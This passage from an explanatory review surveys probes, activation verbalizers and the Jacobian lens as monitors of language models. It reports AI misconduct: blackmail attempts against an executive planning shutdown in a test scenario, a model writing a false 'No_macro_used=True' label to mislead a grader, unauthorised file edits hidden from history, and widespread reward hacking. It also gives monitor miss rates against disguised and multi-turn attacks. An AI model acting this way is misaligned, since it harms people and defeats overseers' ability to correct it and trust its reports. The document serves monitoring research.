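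Because attacks are rare, DeepMind chose its threshold by weighting the rate of false alarms on ordinary requests ten times as heavily as the rate of missed attacks. On the test data, the preferred probe had a weighted error of 2.64%, compared with 2.04% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 6.18% for a probe using the plain average.

The team got a lower error than with either monitor alone by letting the probe decide cases with very high or very low scores and sending the remaining 8% or so to Flash. The margins of error overlap, so the saving in cost is clearer than the gain in accuracy.

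These findings informed DeepMind's use of probes in public versions of Gemini. The published error rates come from test sets, though, and some are high. The preferred probe missed 26% of attacks that developed over several conversation turns and 42% of requests that another model had rewritten to disguise their purpose. Flash missed 14% and 21% of the same attacks and requests, respectively. The team says its methods don't significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence.

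### Anthropic's two-stage system

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports results from real traffic for a similar system, which uses classifiers to stop Claude from helping people make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. In an early version, a small language model checked every exchange and sent about 10% of traffic to a larger one. Because a flag led to another check rather than a refusal, the team could set the first threshold low enough to catch the vast majority of known attacks without turning away a tenth of users' requests.

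The final version replaces the small model with a linear probe, and its second stage combines a probe with a separate classifier. In a trial on live traffic, the system flagged 0.05% of exchanges, compared with 0.38% for an earlier generation. It used less than a fortieth of the computing power of a single large classifier that read everything. People spent more than 1,700 hours trying to defeat the system, and nobody found a single method that drew detailed answers to all eight test questions.

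All the researchers work at Anthropic, and the comparison doesn't isolate the probe's contribution because other parts of the system also changed. But Cunningham and colleagues report that probes and text classifiers tended to make different mistakes, so combining them gave stronger protection than either alone.

### When the unwanted behaviour is common

Rarity is less of a problem for monitors of reward hacking, in which a model earns its reward through a shortcut instead of doing the task as intended. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) tested three of the most capable open-weight models and reports reward hacking in 50% to 96% of runs, depending on the model and benchmark. If half of all runs involve reward hacking, and a probe flags 57% of those runs and 2% of honest ones, about 97% of its alarms are correct. In the example of a million conversations, 0.28% of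 the same probe's alarms were correct.

Goodfire sells an interpretability product called Silico, so it has a commercial interest in showing that such monitors work. It also appears to define reward hacking broadly. Besides more serious cheating, its examples include reasoning about hidden tests and copying a solution from memory after being told to solve the problem independently.

The company compared averages of the hidden states over simple artificial coding examples to find a direction that accompanies reward hacking. To check what the direction represents, it looked for internet texts that activate it strongly. One describes computer makers who design machines to do well on speed tests without being fast in normal use. This supports the claim that the direction is related to gaming a measure, but it also suggests that an agent might cause a false alarm by reading about cheating, or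 by considering a shortcut and rejecting it.

Goodfire says that its probes catch reward hacking that chain-of-thought monitors miss, and that they work well outside their training data. To decide whether to use them, a developer would need to know how many honest runs they flag for each additional case they catch. False alarms matter less for one use Goodfire suggests, finding faulty training tasks that reward cheating, because a developer could look for tasks with unusually many alarms even if some were wrong. Pausing a training run because of one alarm would require more accuracy.

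### Screening, blocking and certifying

Suppose the company with a million daily conversations lowers its probe's threshold until the probe detects 95% of the unsafe ones and flags 10% of the safe ones. The probe would then raise 95 true alarms and about 100,000 false ones a day, which makes it useless as the only alarm. But the company could use it as a first stage and run a language model only on the flagged conversations, about a tenth of the total. If that model detects 90% of unsafe conversations and wrongly flags 0.1% of safe ones, the company ends up with about 86 true alarms and 100 false ones. Running the language model on all million conversations without the probe would produce 90 true alarms and about 1,000 false ones.

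The reduction in false alarms depends on the two monitors making different mistakes. If the probe also flags every safe conversation that the language model wrongly flags, all 1,000 false alarms remain. The reduction in computing power doesn't depend on whether their mistakes overlap. The language model doesn't read the five unsafe conversations that the probe misses, unless a random check selects them.

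A probe must meet a higher standard if it is used for blocking, because each false alarm then burdens a person. With the original threshold, the company would interrupt about 20,000 harmless conversations to stop 57 unsafe ones. Whether this is acceptable depends on the interruption. If the coding agent is about to delete a file, asking the user to confirm takes a few seconds, and the company might tolerate many unnecessary questions. Suspending the user's account on the same evidence would be much harder to justify.

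Certifying safety is the most demanding use, because it relies on the absence of an alarm. If the company's probe detects 57% of unsafe conversations, it misses 43 of every 100. Passing the check lowers the chance that a conversation is unsafe from 100 in a million to 44 in a million. Although 99.99% of the conversations that pass are safe, the check has reduced the risk by only a little more than half.

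The company would also need far more unsafe test cases than most studies have. To be 95% confident that a probe detects at least 99% of unsafe cases, the company would have to test it on 299 independent unsafe cases without a miss. Gao had 38 unsafe cases in AgentDojo, and Zhang and colleagues had 37 runs with explicit false claims. Even a perfect result on 299 cases would apply only to unsafe cases like those in the test, and McKenzie and colleagues warn that people can design inputs to deceive a probe.

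## Can tools that describe activations in words be believed?

Descriptions of activations are a good source of ideas about what a model may be doing, but nobody should believe a particular sentence in one without other evidence. Their main attraction is that nobody has to decide in advance which hazard to look for. If the coding agent copied a customer's passwords, a description of its hidden state might mention them, but it might also mention passwords that don't exist.

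### From an activation to words and back

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe a method that Anthropic published in May 2026. It uses three copies of a language model. The first is the target, which the researchers want to understand and leave unchanged. They train the second as a verbalizer and the third as a reconstructor:

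1. The target reads a text, and the researchers save its hidden state at one token, usually about two-thirds of the way through the layers. They rescale it to length 1.
2. They insert this hidden state into a fixed prompt for the verbalizer, in place of one token's row of numbers. The verbalizer writes a description of up to about 500 tokens.
3. The reconstructor reads only the description and produces a list of numbers as long as the original hidden state.
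4. The researchers measure the difference between the two lists. They adjust the reconstructor to reduce it, and use reinforcement learning to reward the verbalizer for descriptions that make it smaller.

If $h$ is the original hidden state, $\hat{h}$ its reconstruction and $\bar{h}$ the average hidden state over many texts, the usual score is the fraction of variance explained:

$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\text{average of } \lVert h-\hat{h}\rVert^2}{\text{average of } \lVert h-\bar{h}\rVert^2}$$

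The fraction of variance explained (FVE) is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for always guessing the average. If guessing the average gives a squared error of 0.5 and the reconstructor's is 0.2, the FVE is 0.6. The autoencoders in the study reached 0.6 to 0.8.

An ordinary language model writes nonsense when it receives a hidden state in place of a token, so the verbalizer first has to be trained. The team showed Claude Opus 4.5 snippets of text and asked what a language model might be "thinking about" at the end of each. Claude never saw the hidden states, so its summaries were guesses based on the text. The team then fine-tuned the verbalizer to write these summaries from the hidden states, and the reconstructor to produce the hidden states from the summaries. This brought the FVE to about 0.3 or 0.4 before reinforcement learning began.

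### Why low error doesn't make a description true

The reconstruction error doesn't measure whether the descriptions are true. Suppose the hidden state is (1, 0) for texts about cats and (0, 1) for texts about dogs. The verbalizer describes (1, 0) as "about dogs" and (0, 1) as "about cats", and the reconstructor has learned to map each description back to the original state. The error is then zero even though both descriptions are false.

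Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for hidden codes by paraphrasing descriptions, reordering their parts and translating them into French. These changes made the reconstructions only slightly worse, so the reconstructions don't depend much on exact wording. But the code for cats and dogs would probably pass this test too, because translation preserves the false meaning.

Outside researchers later showed that false descriptions can work almost as well as ordinary ones. They used Anthropic's published code to train two autoencoders on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model. Claude wrote ordinary summaries for one autoencoder and, on the researchers' instructions, false statements related to the text for the other. Claude Opus 4.8 then judged whether the verbalizers' claims were true of 1,000 new texts.

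| Claude's summaries | FVE before and after reinforcement learning | Plausible claims before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.61, 0.70 | 21%, 7.6% |
| Deliberately false | 0.33, 0.68 | 0.08%, 0.7% |

The second verbalizer reached nearly the same reconstruction accuracy as the first, although 99.3% of its claims were implausible. A description can therefore be false even when someone can recover the activation from it, and training for reconstruction cannot be relied on to correct false claims by itself. Even the ordinary verbalizer became less accurate during training.

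The false descriptions did contain some useful information. Claude almost always quoted the last word of the text correctly, even when told to lie. Another autoencoder, trained on only the final paragraph of Claude's summaries, which deals with that last word, reached an FVE of 0.67. The earlier paragraphs apparently matter so little for reconstruction that training does little to make them true.

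The experiment doesn't show that every verbalizer is this unreliable. It used one small, dated model and a fifth of the documents Anthropic had used for that model, and no developer would deliberately start with false summaries. Training also removed some kinds of falsehood. When the researchers ended every summary with a call for the destruction of Carthage, the sentence vanished from the descriptions within the first 100 of about 780 training steps. A sentence that is the same for every activation takes up space without helping the reconstructor, but a false claim that varies with the text can help, so training may keep it.

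### How often verbalizers invent details

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used Claude Haiku 4.5 to check the Claude Opus 4.6 verbalizer's claims against the text. About 64% of claims about the general theme were right, compared with 28% of those naming a person or thing and 24% of those giving a specific detail. For a passage about Korean historical records, for instance, the verbalizer named a source that the passage didn't mention. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary of the research, includes another description that quotes "Wearing my white jacket", a phrase that wasn't in the text.

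These claims were far more accurate than the ordinary Qwen verbalizer's, even though the Opus autoencoder had a lower FVE (0.61). A developer therefore can't tell which of two verbalizers is more accurate by comparing their reconstruction scores.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that a claim is more likely to be true if it also appears in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens. But neighbouring hidden states can be similar, and the same verbalizer may make the same mistake about each, so repetition isn't independent confirmation. The team also found that deleting true claims worsened the reconstruction more, on average, than deleting false ones, but the results were too noisy to identify which claims were false.

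These figures concern claims about the text, which anyone can check by reading it. People use verbalizers for their claims about what the model is thinking, and nobody knows how often those claims are wrong. A verbalizer is itself a capable language model, so it could infer a likely thought that the activation doesn't contain.

### Measuring suspicion that a model doesn't write down

The most systematic test of the method concerns evaluation awareness in Claude Opus 4.6. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran seven alignment and nine capability evaluations. They chose 50 random tokens from the model's side of each transcript, had the verbalizer describe the hidden state at each, and used a language model to judge whether each description treated the situation as a test. They counted a transcript as showing awareness if at least one description did so. Two of the researchers graded 186 descriptions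 by hand and agreed with the automatic grader on 97%.

Rare errors add up over a transcript, as they do for an alarm that checks an agent at every step. If one in 1,000 descriptions of ordinary work wrongly referred to a test, and the errors were independent, about 4.9% of ordinary transcripts would count as aware of being tested. The team needed a comparison with real use, so it checked 50 transcripts from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. It counted 2 as aware, and both were conversations about designing evaluations. Anthropic reports a rate below 1% for ordinary conversations on Claude.ai.

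The measured rate was above 5% on 10 of the 16 evaluations. On seven of those, the model never wrote that it suspected a test. For example, the rate was 16% in a test of whether Claude would take destructive actions while coding, such as deleting important files, and 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems.

The model wrote that it suspected a test more than 5% of the time only in an evaluation that tempts it to blackmail someone. In that evaluation, the verbalizer detected suspicion less often than the model expressed it in writing. The 50 sampled tokens came from responses thousands of tokens long, so the sample could easily miss a brief remark. But even hidden states right next to such a remark produced descriptions that didn't mention a test, so the method can miss a suspicion that the model states openly.

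Nobody can observe directly whether a model suspects a test, so the team checked whether the measured rate changed as expected:

- **Tests and real use.** The rate was higher on many evaluations than in real use.
- **Steering.** Adding a vector associated with being tested raised the rate on all six evaluations tried, and subtracting it lowered the rate on all six.
- **Realism.** Claude rewrote the prompts of 11 evaluations to look more like ordinary requests. The rate fell or stayed the same on every one, though several of the differences could be due to chance.

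The first and third checks can't show whether the model suspects a test or the verbalizer recognises a test's typical format. Some descriptions named SWE-bench. Steering leaves the prompts unchanged, but the verbalizer may have been responding partly to the vector the team added. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using the rate only to compare evaluations or conditions. A rate of 26% doesn't mean the model thought there was a 26% chance of being tested.

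### The words a model is ready to say

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) do not train a verbalizer, so they avoid the problem of its guesses. Their Jacobian lens, which Anthropic published in July, finds the words that a hidden state tends to make the model say, immediately or later.

Suppose a researcher slightly increases one number in a hidden state at layer $\ell$ and measures how every number in the final layer changes, at the same token and at later ones. A Jacobian is a table of these effects for every number in the hidden state. Gurnee and colleagues average it over 1,000 texts:

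$$J_{\ell} = \text{average of } \frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}, \qquad t' \ge t$$

Here $t$ is the position of the change and $t'$ is the position of its effect. An effect of +3 in one text and −3 in another averages to zero, so the lens keeps only the effects a direction usually has. To read a hidden state, the researchers multiply it by $J_\ell$ and apply the model's normal final step, which scores every token in the vocabulary. The highest-scoring tokens form a list of words.

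For example, when a model is asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, the lens gives "spider" in the middle layers, a word in neither the prompt nor the answer.

To test whether the model used this word, the researchers swapped the hidden state's strengths along the directions for "spider" and "ant". The model's answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 similar prompts, swaps produced the expected new answer 54% of the time on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

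They also checked whether these directions mattered more than others carrying the same information. For 90 prompts, they found a direction for the unstated word without using the lens, then split it into a part made of lens directions and a remainder. The lens part usually accounted for only 10% to 15% of the variance, but swapping it changed the answer as expected in 61% of cases. Swapping the remainder changed the answer as expected in 28% of cases, and this fell to 6% when the researchers stopped the change from spreading into the lens directions in later layers. These results are much stronger evidence that the model uses the lens directions than a probe's accuracy would be.

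The lens can't invent a quotation, but its output is ambiguous because it gives single tokens with no indication of how they relate. "Fake" appeared when Claude Opus 4.5 read search results that someone had fabricated to deceive it, and also when Opus 4.6 was planning its own deception, an invented software bug.

The lens may also miss behaviour that a model does automatically. Gurnee and colleagues replaced "Spanish" with "French" in Sonnet 4.5's activations while it processed a question about a Spanish passage. Asked for a famous author in the passage's language, the model named Victor Hugo. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote in Spanish. They warn that well-practised misbehaviour might also bypass the directions the lens reads.

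The lens provides some independent support for the evaluation-awareness results. In transcripts from automated audits of Opus 4.6, the verbalizer flagged 198 of about 94,000 positions. A lens score based on the words "fictional" and "simulation" separated these from 594 unflagged positions with an AUROC of 0.853. Making prompts more realistic also lowered the lens score on all 11 evaluations. This agreement makes it less likely that the whole pattern is an artifact of the verbalizer, although both tools could be responding to the test-like format of the text.

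### Suppressing "fake" in a blackmail scenario

Gurnee and colleagues used the lens to find out whether recognising a test affects what a model does. In their scenario, Sonnet 4.5 works as an email assistant. It learns that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut it down that day. As the model read the emails, the lens gave words such as "leverage" and "threat", but also "fake" and "fictional".

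The team chose 28 words and word fragments related to artificial situations, including "fake", "scenario" and "simulation". It removed their directions from the hidden states across the layers where the lens works best, then ran six versions of the scenario 30 times each.

| Result | Unaltered model | Directions removed |
|---|---|---|
| Wrote that the scenario was a test | 71% | 3% |
| Attempted blackmail | 0 of 180 runs | 13 of 180 runs (7%) |

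If the removal made no difference and the runs were independent, the chance of all 13 attempts falling in the altered group would be about one in 10,000. Runs of the same version probably resemble each other, so the evidence is somewhat weaker than that.

The drop from 71% to 3% doesn't by itself show that the model stopped recognising the test. The lens finds directions by their effect on what the model says, so removing the one for "fictional" should make the model less likely to write that word either way. The blackmail attempts are better evidence that the model treated the situation differently.

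Removing 28 directions might have disturbed the model's judgement in some other way, and the comparison with an unaltered model can't rule this out. A better control would remove the directions for the same number of equally active but unrelated words, and check that blackmail remains rare. The researchers also chose the words using the same six versions they tested, so testing a new scenario would show whether the effect is more general.

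Even with the directions removed, the model refrained from blackmail in 93% of runs, and it often gave ethical reasons for refusing. Recognising the test was therefore not its only reason to behave well. In most of the unaltered runs, the model wrote that it recognised the test, so a text monitor could also have detected this. The lens was useful here because it let the researchers change the recognition and observe the effect.

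### A false label in Claude Mythos Preview's code

A case from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview shows how different kinds of evidence can be checked against each other. During training, the model had to complete a task without using macros (shortcuts that expand into longer sequences of instructions). It used one anyway, and its script contained the line "No_macro_used=True". According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, the verbalizer's descriptions suggested that the model was thinking about a grader and had added the line to mislead it. The model's output mentioned neither a grader nor an intent to mislead.

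The transcript alone proves that the model broke the rule and that its label was false. A careful text monitor could have found this contradiction. But the transcript doesn't show the model's motive. The label was at the top of the script, so the model might have intended to avoid macros when it wrote the label and then failed to correct the label later.

The description suggests deliberate deception rather than such a mistake. But the verbalizer might have guessed the motive, as a person reading the script might. *White-Box Interpretability* says that it was an earlier version of Mythos Preview, and that Anthropic gave more weight to concepts that appeared at several positions.

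Other internal signals could help decide between the two explanations. In another incident, the model edited files without permission and then hid the edits from the change history. Anthropic found that features associated with concealment and avoiding suspicion were active in incidents like this. If the same features were active when the model wrote the false macro label, but inactive when it wrote a true one, deception would become more likely. The researchers could also rerun the task with and without signs of an automatic grader. If the false label appeared only when the model expected a grader, this would support the verbalizer's account without relying on any description.

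### Confirming a hypothesis

A description can lead researchers to evidence they wouldn't otherwise have looked for. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in another language. In one case, a user wrote about drinking vodka, and the model replied in Russian. The verbalizer's descriptions of the model's activations referred to Russian even before the word "vodka", so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suspected that the training data contained prompts translated into English with replies left in the original language. They searched the data and found such examples.

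The discovery supports their explanation of the behaviour, but it doesn't prove that the descriptions correctly showed when the model started to represent Russian. When Gurnee and colleagues examined the same transcript at one layer, the lens produced no specifically Russian words before "vodka". The lens may have failed to detect a representation of Russian, or the verbalizer may have been wrong. The model still answered in Russian when the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne", so the Russian answer didn't depend on that word.

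Researchers can also test a description by editing it. Opus 4.6 completed a rhyme about a carrot with "rabbit", and the verbalizer's description suggested that the model had planned the word a line earlier. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description, edited related words, and ran both the original and the edited version through the reconstructor. Adding the difference between the two results to the model's hidden state changed the rhyme as intended about half of the time. But the added vector might have made the model more likely to write "mouse" whether or not it had planned "rabbit".

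A second experiment avoids this problem. The team asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number under a system prompt that rewarded even ones, and the model almost always gave an even number. The team then changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description and steered the model with the difference between the two versions. This made the model give odd numbers more often than steering with a random vector did. No number in the edited description could have suggested the new answers, so this is better evidence that the model used the information described. However, the original behaviour was fragile, and the team couldn't reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

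Anthropic also tested whether verbalizers help an AI auditor find a hidden motive that researchers had trained into a version of Claude Haiku 3.5. Anthropic reports that auditors with a verbalizer succeeded in 12% to 15% of attempts without access to the training data, compared with less than 3% for auditors without one. Even with this large improvement, a failed search is weak evidence of safety. By the earlier calculation, an auditor who starts with a 10% suspicion would lower it only to about 8.6% after one failed attempt at a 15% success rate. The choice of layer also mattered, as verbalizers trained on a later layer described some of the model's odd habits but not the motive behind them.

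Cost limits how widely developers can use verbalizers. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to describe every token in a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens. The coding agent's company could afford to run a verbalizer on selected parts of a suspicious transcript, but it would need a cheaper monitor to find that transcript first.
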